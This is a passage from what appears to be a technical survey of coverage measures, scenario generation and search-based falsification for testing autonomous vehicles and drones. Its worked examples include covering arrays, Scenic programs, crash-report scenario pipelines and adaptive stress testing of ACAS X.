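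SCOUT's average F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. For conflicts involving a turning vehicle, its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.72, so it missed about 28 per cent of them.

False alarms may matter more than misses in a coverage score. If one example is enough to count a type of conflict as covered, a single false alarm can hide its complete absence. The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they seem, because a mostly automated system produced the labels that the study treats as human. Yildiz and colleagues tested whether SCOUT reproduces labels, not whether higher coverage goes with finding more of a fleet's faults.

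### Ways for a traffic rule to apply

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, start from driving rules based on Virginia law. Each rule has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and a requirement that the vehicle must then meet. In the rule for overtaking a bicycle, the precondition is

behind(car, bike) ∧ safe_distance(car, bike) ∧ **F** behind(bike, car).

The symbol ∧ means "and", and **F** means "at some later time". The car must start a safe distance behind the bicycle and eventually be ahead of it, because a test in which the car never passes the bicycle cannot show whether it overtakes safely.

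STADA lists the distinct ways to satisfy a precondition, and coverage is the share that occur in the simulations. One rule concerns a car that starts to follow another too closely, which means that it is now behind the other car, in the same lane and too close. Before that, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, of which only four are physically possible.

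A second score counts only the starting points where exactly one condition is false. Like MC/DC, it isolates the effect of each condition. A third records whether the tests ever satisfied the precondition.

STADA creates tests by building a scene graph for each starting point, placing the vehicles in CARLA and planning paths that should make the rule apply. It also adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them near the car under test. Saha and colleagues ran 80 simulations for each of two driving systems. STADA covered 12 of 15 possible cases with both systems. The best alternative, random placement with ten times as many vehicles, covered five.

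STADA had an advantage in this comparison because it builds tests from the same list that is used for scoring. Some gaps came from the driving systems. For example, no method covered a rule about overtaking in the opposing lane, because neither system had learned to do this and both stayed behind the other vehicle, so more tests of the same kind would not help. The study reports how often the rules applied but not how many violations the extra coverage revealed.

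### Simulators that learn

An ordinary simulator puts rain on the road when a tester requests it. A learned simulator, often called a world model, generates the scene from patterns in its training data, and the result may not match the request. *WM-Cov* gives the example of a tester who requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets only vehicles in daylight.

The method therefore compares the situations that testers requested, those that occurred, and those that are valid evidence. A crash caused by a defect in the map, for example, is not valid evidence. In one trial with two driving systems, 304 of 360 requests produced complete runs and the other 56 produced partial ones.

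The coverage score combines separate features with pairs of features:

Cov = α Σ *w*_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair.

Cov_d is the share of boxes filled for feature *d*, such as weather, and *w*_d is that feature's weight. The weights add up to 1. Cov_pair is the share of boxes filled for pairs of features, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose testers have four kinds of weather and five kinds of interaction. They fill three weather boxes (75 per cent), four interaction boxes (80 per cent) and six of the 20 pairs (30 per cent). With equal weights and α = 0.5,

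Cov = 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.80) + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.5375.

The score is about 54 per cent. The same tests would score 77.5 per cent if α were 1 and 30 per cent if it were 0, so a developer who reports the score also needs to report α.

The researchers tested several ways of choosing 100 runs from two collections. The first contained 1,219 simulated events, of which 690 were artefacts of the simulation and 230 were valid failures of the driving system. They built the second to imitate the output of a learned simulator.

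| Basis for choosing 100 runs | Valid failures, first collection | Valid failures, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15 | 71 |
| Coverage only | 17 | 47 |
| Risk only | 100 | 61 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 99 | 76 |

Choosing runs for coverage alone barely beat random choice in the first collection and did much worse than random choice in the second. However, it found all six kinds of failure there, while random choice found five, so counting failures alone understates its value. WM-Cov's combined score rewards risk and realism as well as coverage, and penalises artefacts, so its better results do not show that coverage by itself finds failures.

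The labels are also uncertain. In an audit of 141 runs, only 41 per cent of labels agreed exactly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most of the disagreement was about which failures were duplicates, and the audit identified artefacts without error.

### A cyclist and a parked lorry

Suppose the courier's developers have run one test, in which the courier follows a cyclist on a dry day and stays behind when the cyclist moves out to pass a parked lorry. They now consider making it rain, letting the courier overtake the cyclist, or adding an oncoming car while the courier still waits.

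| Change to the first test | Traffic graph of Mühlenstädt and Bause | STADA, for the rule on overtaking a bicycle | *WM-Cov* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | Not new | Not new | New, if rain has its own box |
| The courier overtakes in the other lane | New | New | New, as a different behaviour |
| An oncoming car appears | New | Not new | New only if it changes a box such as interaction or risk |

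The traffic graph contains road users and lanes but no weather, so the cyclist in the rain produces the same graph as the cyclist in dry weather unless speeds or distances change. STADA's precondition also omits rain, and Saha and colleagues ran all their simulations in clear midday weather. WM-Cov includes operating conditions, so it can count the rain as new.

Overtaking changes all three scores because it changes the courier's lane in the graph, satisfies STADA's precondition, and counts as a different behaviour in WM-Cov. The oncoming car adds a node and at least one edge to the graph, but it does not affect the STADA score while the courier stays behind the cyclist.

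The most useful measure depends on the courier's faults. If its brakes need more distance on wet roads than its software allows, the rain test could reveal a crash, even though two of the measures count that test as a repeat. If the software loses track of the cyclist when another vehicle approaches, the test with the oncoming car is more useful. A developer who chose tests only to raise one score could skip the test that would have found the fault.

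### Access, cost and human-made lists

The measures also differ in what testers need before they can calculate a score.

| Measure | Access needed | Main cost | Dependence on a human-made list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Inside of the network | Recording neuron outputs | None, but someone sets the threshold |
| Parameter coverage | Planner's parameters | Repeated simulations with changed values | The planner's own parameters |
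| PhysCov | Sensor readings and a model of the vehicle's motion | Calculating reachable shapes | None, but someone sets the precision |
| S3C | Sensor data | Producing scene graphs | Types of object and relationship |
| Traffic graphs | Map and positions of road users | Matching patterns or training a network | 18 patterns, or only the rules for building graphs |
| Pedestrian behaviour | Simulated pedestrians' actions | Running the simulations | Possible actions |
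| SCOUT | Features from the perception software | Labelling scenes for training | 68 types of conflict |
| STADA | Simulator and control of the car's route | Writing formal rules and running simulations | Driving rules |
| WM-Cov | Record of each run | Checking that runs are valid | Boxes for each feature |

An outside assessor without access to the software's internals could still use traffic graphs or WM-Cov if the developer supplied records of the runs, but could not calculate neuron or parameter coverage without the developer's help. SCOUT requires little extra computation on a vehicle that already produces the necessary features, but a manufacturer with different perception software would probably have to retrain it.

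Scene graphs can take a lot of work to set up because the relevant relationships depend on the task. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* reports that few open-source graph generators are easy to use without modification.

Neuron coverage and PhysCov come closest to working without a list of situations, and a new kind of object can change their scores even if nobody has named it. But developers cannot tell from either score that the tests lack snow, for example. Measures built on named categories let them identify that gap directly, provided someone has put snow on the list.

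## Building test situations to order

A coverage score can show a courier robot's developers that none of their tests contained snow, but they still have to create tests with snow. Writing thousands of tests by hand would take about as long as analysing thousands of combinations by hand. Engineers have therefore built tools that produce tests from a description, such as a list of factors, a model of the surroundings, a short program or a collection of crash reports. Unlike search methods, these tools do not use the system's failures to decide what to try next.

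### Five tests instead of sixteen

The simplest description of a test situation is a list of factors and their values. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array as a table with one row per test and one column per factor. The array has strength *t* if, for any *t* columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. An array of strength 2 covers all pairs of values from different factors.

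Suppose the courier's developers choose four yes/no factors: snow, darkness, a pedestrian and a parked van. Testing every combination of all four takes 2⁴ = 16 tests. The factors form six pairs with four combinations each, so there are 24 pairwise combinations to cover, and each test covers six of them.

Lawrence and colleagues describe how to build the smallest array. The first row is all zeros. The rows below it consist of the four different columns that contain three ones and one zero.

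| Test | Snow | Darkness | Pedestrian | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, test 1 gives 0 and 0. The two columns have their other zeros in different rows, so one row gives 0 and 1 and another gives 1 and 0. The remaining two rows both give 1 and 1.

Four tests can cover every pair of values for at most three yes/no factors, because four tests leave no room to repeat a pair. The saving over testing every combination grows quickly as factors are added. Ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover all their pairs.

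The five tests leave out some ordinary situations, such as a pedestrian in daylight with no van. None combines all four factors, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only when a pedestrian comes out from behind a van on a dark, snowy street. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of software failures. It still treats covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing, because a fault may depend on more factors than the array combines.

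### From a table to a real street

Some combinations are impossible, such as a left turn on a straight road. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that excludes them. In a small example, three kinds of weather, two kinds of road and three manoeuvres give 21 pairs of values, or 20 without the impossible turn. An optimisation program chooses each new test to cover as many uncovered pairs as possible. After "sunny, straight road, drive straight", it proposes "rainy, T-junction, U-turn", which covers three new pairs.

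The tool then looks for a suitable place on a digital map. It recognises a T-junction by the angles between the roads, which should be close to 180, 90 and 90 degrees. It gives the vehicle a start and a destination, adds other road users, and replaces each descriptive value with a number from that value's range. "Cloudy", for instance, means cloudiness between 0.3 and 1.

Li and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo 6 driving software on a map of part of San Francisco. They ran each of 15 combinations three times, varying the details. Of the 45 tests, 39 revealed a problem, but only five involved a collision or a near miss. Apollo sometimes failed to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first. Other problems arose because the simulator's map differed from Apollo's own. The study did not compare these tests with 45 random ones, so it does not show that covering pairs helped.

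The map also limited what the tests could find. It had no roads on which Apollo would overtake in the oncoming lane, so head-on collisions could happen only if another driver broke the law.

### Models of what can happen next

A row in a covering array describes the start of a test, while a world model also describes how the surroundings can change. Such a model can be written as a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move the tokens between places. A transition can fire only when every place that feeds it holds a token.

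In a net for the parked van, a token for the pedestrian might start at "behind the van", move to "in the lane" when the pedestrian steps out, and end at "far pavement". A second token might represent an oncoming car that appears and then passes the van. Each path through the net is a possible test. The pedestrian's two events and the car's two events can happen in 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 orders. A third road user with two events raises the number to 90.

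One measure of a Petri net's coverage is the share of its places and transitions that the tests visit. A single run in which the pedestrian crosses before the car appears visits all of them, so it scores 100 per cent but leaves the other five orders of events untested. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool TraModeAVTest, which builds Petri nets from traffic regulations and uses pairwise combinations to handle parallel events. The tool then assigns numbers, such as speeds, to each path.

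Anneliese Andrews and colleagues earlier explored several coverage criteria for world models. Hawkins and Alexander note that some of these criteria produced test sets of manageable size, but that the group did not evaluate how well the tests found faults.

In *A Concept for Testing Robustness and Safety of the Context-Aware Behaviour* (2012), Micskei, Szatmári and colleagues proposed modelling the system's context along with its requirements. Software would use the models to generate complex situations, check the record of each run and calculate coverage. For the courier, such a model might describe verges as grass-covered strips beside roads. The generator could then place verges, cars and children in arrangements nobody had considered, but every verge would be covered in grass, as in the model.

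### Coverage reports that choose the next batch

Chip designers have long used coverage reports to decide which tests to generate next, a method called coverage-driven verification. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues adapted it to robots that work directly with people in *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015). Their *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) extends that work and tests a robot with a humanoid torso and two arms as it hands an object to a person.

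The person starts the handover with a voice command. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and waits for a second command. It then checks the person's gaze, the pressure on the object and the position of the person's hand. It should let go only if all three show that the person is ready.

The test software has four parts. A generator produces a sequence of actions for a simulated person, a driver carries them out, a checker monitors for broken requirements, and a collector records coverage. The generator first chooses an action, such as looking at the object, then samples its details, such as a head angle between 15 and 40 degrees.

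Araiza-Illan and colleagues counted combinations of what the person did and how the robot responded, 20 of which should be reachable if the software is correct. They started with random actions, and in 55 of the first 100 tests the person never activated the robot. To reach the missing combinations, they used a hand-built model of the handover and a model checker, a program that systematically explores the paths through a model. The checker found a path to each missing combination, and the person's actions on that path became a new test.

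| Batch | Tests | Combinations covered so far, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 100 | 7 |
| Actions from the model | 160 | 15 |
| The same actions with shorter time limits | 180 | 20 |

A separate experiment measured which safety requirements the tests exercised. In 200 tests, half with random actions and half that always activated the robot, the robot never had to release the object. Four tests from the model exercised every requirement, and in one of them the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the permitted 250 millimetres per second. The robot broke the general speed limit in all 204 tests, so any of them would have revealed that flaw.

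The random tests did find one failure that the others missed. In two of the 100, the robot closed its gripper when the person's hand was too close. In the model, the person and the robot both followed the handover protocol, so it was a poor source of tests in which the person did something strange. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend using both kinds, because random tests can produce situations the engineer has not foreseen.

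### One sentence, many tests

A scenario language lets an engineer describe a type of encounter in a short program and have a computer fill in the details. Fremont and Yue (2018) introduced *Scenic*, a language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Their example of bumper-to-bumper traffic takes about 20 lines. In a later version, presented in *Scenic* (2020), programs can also describe how road users behave over time.

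Suppose the courier's developers want tests in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. They would specify a van at the kerb ahead of the courier, a pedestrian behind it, and a rule that the pedestrian starts walking when the courier comes within a certain distance. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the same kind of distance trigger for a badly parked car that pulls out into traffic.

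The developers fix some details and give ranges for others, such as the trigger distance and walking speed. They can also add hard constraints, which must always hold (for example, that the van hides the pedestrian at the start), and soft constraints, which need to hold only with a given probability. Scenic can set any detail the program leaves open, such as the van's colour.

The same program can produce very different encounters. For example, the courier might travel at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) on a path between 1.5 and 4 metres from where the pedestrian starts.

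| Trigger distance | Walking speed | Pedestrian's position when the courier arrives, if it does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 1 m/s | 1 m out, still beside the van |
| 28 m | 1 m/s | 2 m out, in the courier's path |
| 42 m | 2 m/s | 6 m out, already past |

All three tests fit the developers' sentence, but only the second would end in a collision if the courier failed to react. One program may therefore produce many tests but few difficult ones.

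To attach a coverage goal, the developers name the quantities that matter and divide their ranges into boxes. The OpenSCENARIO DSL, a scenario language from the standards body ASAM, has an instruction called "cover" for this purpose. Trigger distances from 10 to 50 metres in steps of 10 give four boxes, and walking speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second in steps of 0.5 give another four, so there are 16 pairs to fill. If each test is equally likely to land in any of them, filling all 16 takes an average of

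16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54 tests.

A generator that draws only from the empty boxes needs 16.

Filling those boxes covers only the encounter with the van. Li and colleagues argue that languages such as Scenic suit a small number of known scenarios, and cannot easily support a claim to have covered an operational design domain such as the city of Munich. They were comparing Scenic with their own tool, which had beaten a Scenic-based entry in a 2021 competition. But their point holds for any program that describes a single encounter, and someone still has to decide which programs to write.

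### From a goal to a run

OpenSCENARIO exists in two forms that share little besides the name. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) explains that the older XML form lists a scenario's steps, while the DSL can state the scenario's goal. In XML, an engineer might tell the pedestrian to start walking after three seconds. In the DSL, the engineer might require the pedestrian to be in the lane when the courier is 10 metres away, and let software work out when the pedestrian should start walking.

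That software is hard to build. *OSC2Runner* (2026) describes the step from a stated goal to a continuous simulation as a bottleneck. RoadLogic addresses this by turning the scenario into a logic problem for a solver, and a motion planner then produces the detailed movements. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) instead translates the definitions into behaviours that the CARLA simulator can run. Engineers also have to learn the language. *VAST* (2026) finds that the DSL is hard to learn and still changing, while the XML form tends to be long and complicated.

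Even a correct translation may not produce the requested encounter, because the courier makes its own decisions. If it slows down as soon as it detects the van, the pedestrian may cross long before the courier arrives. The developers therefore need to measure coverage during the run.

### Language models and crash reports

Language models can write scenario programs from ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation, in which models extracted facts from accident reports, filled in an intermediate form, or wrote the final program. They warn that a model's output can be valid code and still describe an implausible event, and that small changes in the wording of a request can change the result substantially. They also found no standard measures of quality, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

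*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a pipeline that restricts the language model to filling in a form. GPT-4o mini reads the text and sketch in an American crash report and records the weather, road layout, vehicles and traffic rule involved. It then checks its entries against the report. An ordinary program inserts the entries into a Scenic template and replaces fixed numbers with ranges, so that a speed of 10 metres per second becomes 8 to 12. Each crash can produce 2,000 variations.

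The researchers compared the model's forms with handwritten ones for 50 crashes. The model got the weather and road entries right every time, and was 97 to 98 per cent accurate on vehicles and rules. Two people compared 20 of the simulated scenarios with the original reports. For the two best-scoring scenarios, one on a straight road and one at an intersection, they chose "match", the highest of four grades, in more than 80 per cent of their ratings.

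The tests reproduced the traffic violations in the reports when run in simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system. This is evidence that the scenarios were faithful to the reports, but not necessarily that Autoware was at fault. In one crash, for example, the other driver had fallen asleep and drifted across the centre line.

The form also covers less than the reports do. It allows only cars and trucks as road users, so it can't include the pedestrian behind the van, and the templates cover four road layouts. If a report omits the other vehicle's direction, the program assumes the vehicle was oncoming, because that is the most dangerous case. The form accepts "snowy" as a type of weather but has no entry for what covers the verge, so even if a model correctly interprets a report of a car sliding on a snowy verge, it has nowhere to record that detail.

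Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, removed most of their crash records before a model processed any. They started with 2,295 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept 235, excluding those with censored descriptions and those with movements that their simulator could not easily reproduce, such as reversing. They counted 25 possible types of crash, based on the road, the two vehicles' movements and whether there were roadworks. Only 14 types occurred in the 235 records, and one type accounted for 104 of them. Only nine crashes involved roadworks.

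The researchers grouped the records into 20 clusters and had GPT-5.2 write a scenario for each. The scenarios covered 11 types, which is 79 per cent of the types in the records but 44 per cent of those considered possible. The researchers counted 17 of the 20 scenarios as fully matching the intended type. That count may be too high, since in one case both vehicles should have been turning left but the model described the vehicle under test as driving straight on. The records in another cluster contained no useful description, so the model invented a plausible crash.

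The tests still showed that the simulated vehicle often hit traffic cones, although it kept a safe distance from larger vehicles. They would have missed this weakness if the clustering had dropped the nine crashes at roadworks.

A valid scenario file can also fail to produce a usable test. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) used six language models to generate variations on 30 known failures of Autoware. One method gave the models the cause of each failure, and the other gave them only a summary of the scenario and its symptom.

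| Result | Cause given | Cause not given |
|---|---|---|
| Valid scenario files | 180 | 180 |
| Runs with camera recordings | 177 | 173 |
| Runs with a log of the software's messages | 101 | 94 |
| Runs in which the checker reported a failure | 94 | 87 |
| Runs selected for review as possible repeats of the original cause | 84 | 72 |

Every file was valid, but only 56 per cent of runs in the first column and 52 per cent in the second produced a message log. The last row counts candidates for human review, so it does not show how many tests reproduced the original fault.

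### Learning from traffic logs

Diffusion models can learn from recorded traffic without a written description. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded movements in small steps until no pattern remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a scenario, the network starts with pure noise and gradually turns it into movements that suit a given map. Zhou and colleagues report that the scenarios can be varied and realistic, but may look right and still break the laws of motion unless another program filters them.

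*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) checks validity by counting how many simulated road users collide or leave the road. One comparison method had a collision rate of 7.30 per cent and an off-road rate of 6.13 per cent. The paper measures realism partly by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of accelerations in simulated and real traffic. This is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real ones. If every simulated driver accelerated 0.5 metres per second squared harder than its real counterpart, the distance would be 0.5.

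High realism can mean that a model has mostly learned ordinary driving. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), which uses a different kind of generative model, had about 20,000 traffic scenarios to learn from but only about 500 dangerous ones, a fifth of which were set aside for evaluation. None of the real recordings contained a collision. The researchers also measured how close vehicles came to colliding, because a model that generated only uneventful traffic would score well on collision rate.

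Both studies generally treat collisions between simulated road users as errors, since most of them are. But the courier's accident on the snow began when two other cars crashed in front of it. A generator trained on crash-free recordings and tuned to avoid collisions would seldom create such a crash.

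## Searching simulation for failures

Search methods look for crashes directly. A program runs a test, scores how close the test came to harm, and uses the score to choose the next test. Engineers call this score a criticality measure. One example is the shortest distance between a courier robot and a pedestrian.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) divides a simulation into the system under test, its environment, and disturbances, meaning anything that can vary by chance, such as wind or a pedestrian's movements. The search program chooses the disturbances and treats the rest as a black box, so it needs the outcome of each run but not the internal workings of the software.

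Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that a failure is impossible in that model, but it becomes impractical as systems grow. A search in simulation can handle the full software of a large system, but failures may remain even if it finds none.

### Breeding dangerous encounters

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of tests, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and slightly altering those with the highest scores. In *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2014) used one to test software that keeps drones from colliding. It found some failures that random generation took a long time to find.

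Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, tested ACAS XU, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A computer, rather than a developer, derives the system's avoidance rules from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold and a list of rewards and penalties, so the rules are only as good as the model. The source code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from technical reports.

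They described each encounter between two drones with nine numbers:

- the first drone's ground speed and vertical speed
- the time until the drones are closest if neither reacts, and the horizontal distance, angle and vertical distance between them at that moment
- the second drone's ground speed, direction and vertical speed

The generator works backwards from the drones' closest approach to find where the second drone starts. Suppose the first drone flies level and the second descends at 2 metres per second. If the second should be 17 metres above the first after 20 seconds, it must start 17 + (2 × 20) = 57 metres above it. This encoding let the researchers restrict the search to encounters that would end in a collision or a near miss if neither drone took action.

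They ran each encounter 100 times, because the simulation included random disturbances, and scored it with

fitness = (1/100) Σ 10,000 / (1 + *d*ₖ),

where *d*ₖ is the smallest distance between the drones in run *k*, or 0 if they collide. If distances are in metres, a collision scores 10,000, a miss by 9 metres scores 1,000 and a miss by 99 metres scores 100. The algorithm can therefore tell which encounters are getting warmer before it has found a single collision.

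But the score is only a rough guide to danger. An encounter in which the drones miss each other by 9 metres in every run scores 1,000. If they collide in nine of 100 runs and miss by 99 metres in the other 91, the encounter scores 991, though it is clearly worse.

The researchers bred five generations of 200 encounters, which took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop. Most encounters in the first generation scored low, and each later generation had more high scorers. In most of the high-scoring encounters, one drone descended while the other climbed towards it from behind. The drones collided in about 80 to 90 of 100 runs of such an encounter, compared with fewer than five for a head-on encounter.

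Zou and colleagues suggest that the drones approach each other from behind so slowly that the software calculates a low risk and gives no command, even when they are very close. A small disturbance is then enough to make them collide. The researchers did not confirm this explanation, and they could not guarantee that their version performs like the real ACAS XU. The result gives the developers something to check but does not establish a fault in the real software.

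### Dangerous but simple

A search that aims only for danger can succeed by making a test unrealistically crowded. In *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) looked for encounters that were both dangerous and simple, assuming that encounters with fewer drones are more likely to happen. They tested ORCA-3D, an open-source algorithm in which each drone makes at least half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a conflict.

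They counted an incident whenever another drone came within 20 metres of the drone under test both horizontally and vertically. Each encounter had two scores:

danger = 1 / (1 + *p*)

simplicity = 1 − (*n* − 2) / 9

Here *n* is the number of drones, from 2 to 11, and *p* is how far the closest drone stayed outside the limits. To calculate *p*, the program adds the metres beyond 20 horizontally to the metres beyond 20 vertically. The table applies the scores to three invented encounters.

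| Encounter | Drones | *p* | Danger | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| C | 2 | 4 m | 0.20 | 1.00 |

B beats A because it is just as dangerous and simpler. Neither B nor C beats the other, since each scores higher on one measure. The algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks first the encounters that no other encounter beats, called the Pareto front. It creates new encounters from the best ones by swapping drones between them, removing drones, and changing speeds, directions and distances.

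The researchers ran five random searches of 100,000 encounters each and found no incidents. They then ran five evolutionary searches of the same size, and three of these found incidents. The simplest incident involved four drones. Two drones above the one under test caused it to descend, and it came too close to a third that was climbing from below.

The evolutionary searches were also faster, taking roughly 210 seconds each instead of 400, because they favoured encounters with fewer drones, which are quicker to simulate.

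After the random searches, the researchers had inferred that ORCA-3D could very likely handle more than 11 drones. The four-drone incident shows that 500,000 tests without an incident do not establish that every encounter with 11 drones, or even with four, is safe. The tests do support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about six in every million encounters from that generator end in an incident.

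A developer who had run only one evolutionary search might have drawn the same wrong conclusion, because two of the five searches found no incidents. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attach statistical confidence to their results. Random generation can provide that confidence if the tests occur in the same proportions as in real operation, so they suggest using both methods.

### How much room a run leaves

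Closest distance works well as a score when the only rule is to avoid a collision. Other rules concern what happens over time, such as "after the pedestrian steps out, the courier must stop within three seconds". Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They can then calculate a run's robustness, which is the margin by which it satisfies or breaks a rule.

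Suppose the rule is "always stay at least 2 metres away from the pedestrian". If *d*ₜ is the distance at step *t*, the robustness is

ρ = minₜ (*d*ₜ − 2).

For a run of five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance minus 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The smallest number in the last row is 0.5, so the courier obeyed the rule with half a metre to spare. If the distance at step 3 had been 1.6 metres, the robustness would have been −0.4, and a negative value means the courier broke the rule.

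"Always" takes the minimum value over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum, because one good moment satisfies it. Likewise, "and" takes the smaller of its two conditions' values, and "or" takes the larger.

Searching for a run with negative robustness is called falsification. Lee and colleagues cite a tool called S-TaLiRo that uses general-purpose optimisation methods for this, including simulated annealing. Suppose the only thing that varies is when the pedestrian steps out:

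1. The program runs a test in which the pedestrian steps out after 1.0 second, and the robustness is 0.5.
2. It changes the time slightly, to 1.2 seconds. The robustness falls to 0.3, so the program moves to this test and continues from there.
3. It tries 1.1 seconds, and the robustness rises to 0.4. This is a step in the wrong direction, but the program may still accept it, with probability exp(−0.1 / *T*).

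*T*, called the temperature, falls as the search continues. The program accepts the step in the third test 37 per cent of the time when *T* is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent of the time when *T* is 0.02. Accepting some worse steps early helps the search escape from places where every small change raises the robustness, even though a much lower value exists elsewhere.

Robustness can be misleading when a rule combines quantities with different units. If the courier must stay 2 metres away and keep below 1 metre per second, a run might have margins of 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second. The score is the smaller number, 0.2, although the distance margin may be more worrying. If distance were measured in centimetres, the speed margin would determine the score almost regardless of how close the courier came. Engineers therefore have to scale the margins before combining them.

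The scenario with the lowest robustness may also be improbable. A pedestrian who sprints straight at the courier will probably produce a lower score than one who steps out without looking, but the second is much more common.

### Rewarding failures that are likely

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. They reason that failures are almost always possible in fields such as driving, because an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so developers need to know which failures are likely enough to matter.

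Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. The actions here are disturbances, and the reward is

- *R*_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* is how far it was from failing
- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each earlier step, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability density of disturbance *x* in state *s*

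Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a sequence of common events earns more than a sequence of rare ones.

Suppose a pedestrian near the courier makes three moves. At each move, the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9 or turns suddenly with probability 0.1. The bonus for a failure is 10.

| Pedestrian's moves | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
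|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, on, on | Misses by 3 m | 0.729 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| On, on, turn | Collision | 0.081 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Turn, turn, turn | Collision | 0.001 | −6.9 | 3.1 |

The collision that takes one sudden turn scores highest. Without the bonus, the miss would score higher than the collision that takes three turns, so the bonus has to be large enough that every failure scores higher than every miss. All failures get the same bonus, regardless of severity.

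The researchers tested ACAS X, the system for crewed aircraft that ACAS XU is based on. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied a prototype as a compiled program whose internal state they could not access, so they could not save the simulation's state partway through a run and return to it later. Instead, they controlled the random seeds that determined each disturbance, so the search program could return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there.

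The program organises these sequences of seeds as a tree that branches at each step, and explores it with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each branching point, it picks the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average reward that followed when it used that seed, *n* is how often it has used it, *N* is how often it has visited the branching point, and *c* controls how much it explores. The researchers set *c* to 100. Suppose that, after 11 visits, one seed has an average of −20 from ten tries and another has −30 from a single try. Their values are about 29 and 125, so the program tries the second seed again. The first has a better average, but the program has too little evidence about the second to give up on it.

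The program adds new seeds to a branching point gradually. After *N* visits, a point can have at most 0.5 × *N*^0.85 seeds, or about 25 after 100 visits and 177 after 1,000. This limit makes the program return to promising seeds instead of always trying new ones. When it reaches an unexplored part of the tree, it adds one new point, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the reward to update the averages.

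### Near mid-air collisions

ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft is about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision. Lee and colleagues simulated pilots who followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search varied how the pilots flew when they had no instruction, and how they turned and changed speed throughout. A near mid-air collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

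The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25.

These percentages are not accident rates, because the search picked disturbances that would cause trouble. In a separate evaluation of almost six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with about 2.2 for the older system, TCAS. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's replacement in September 2018.

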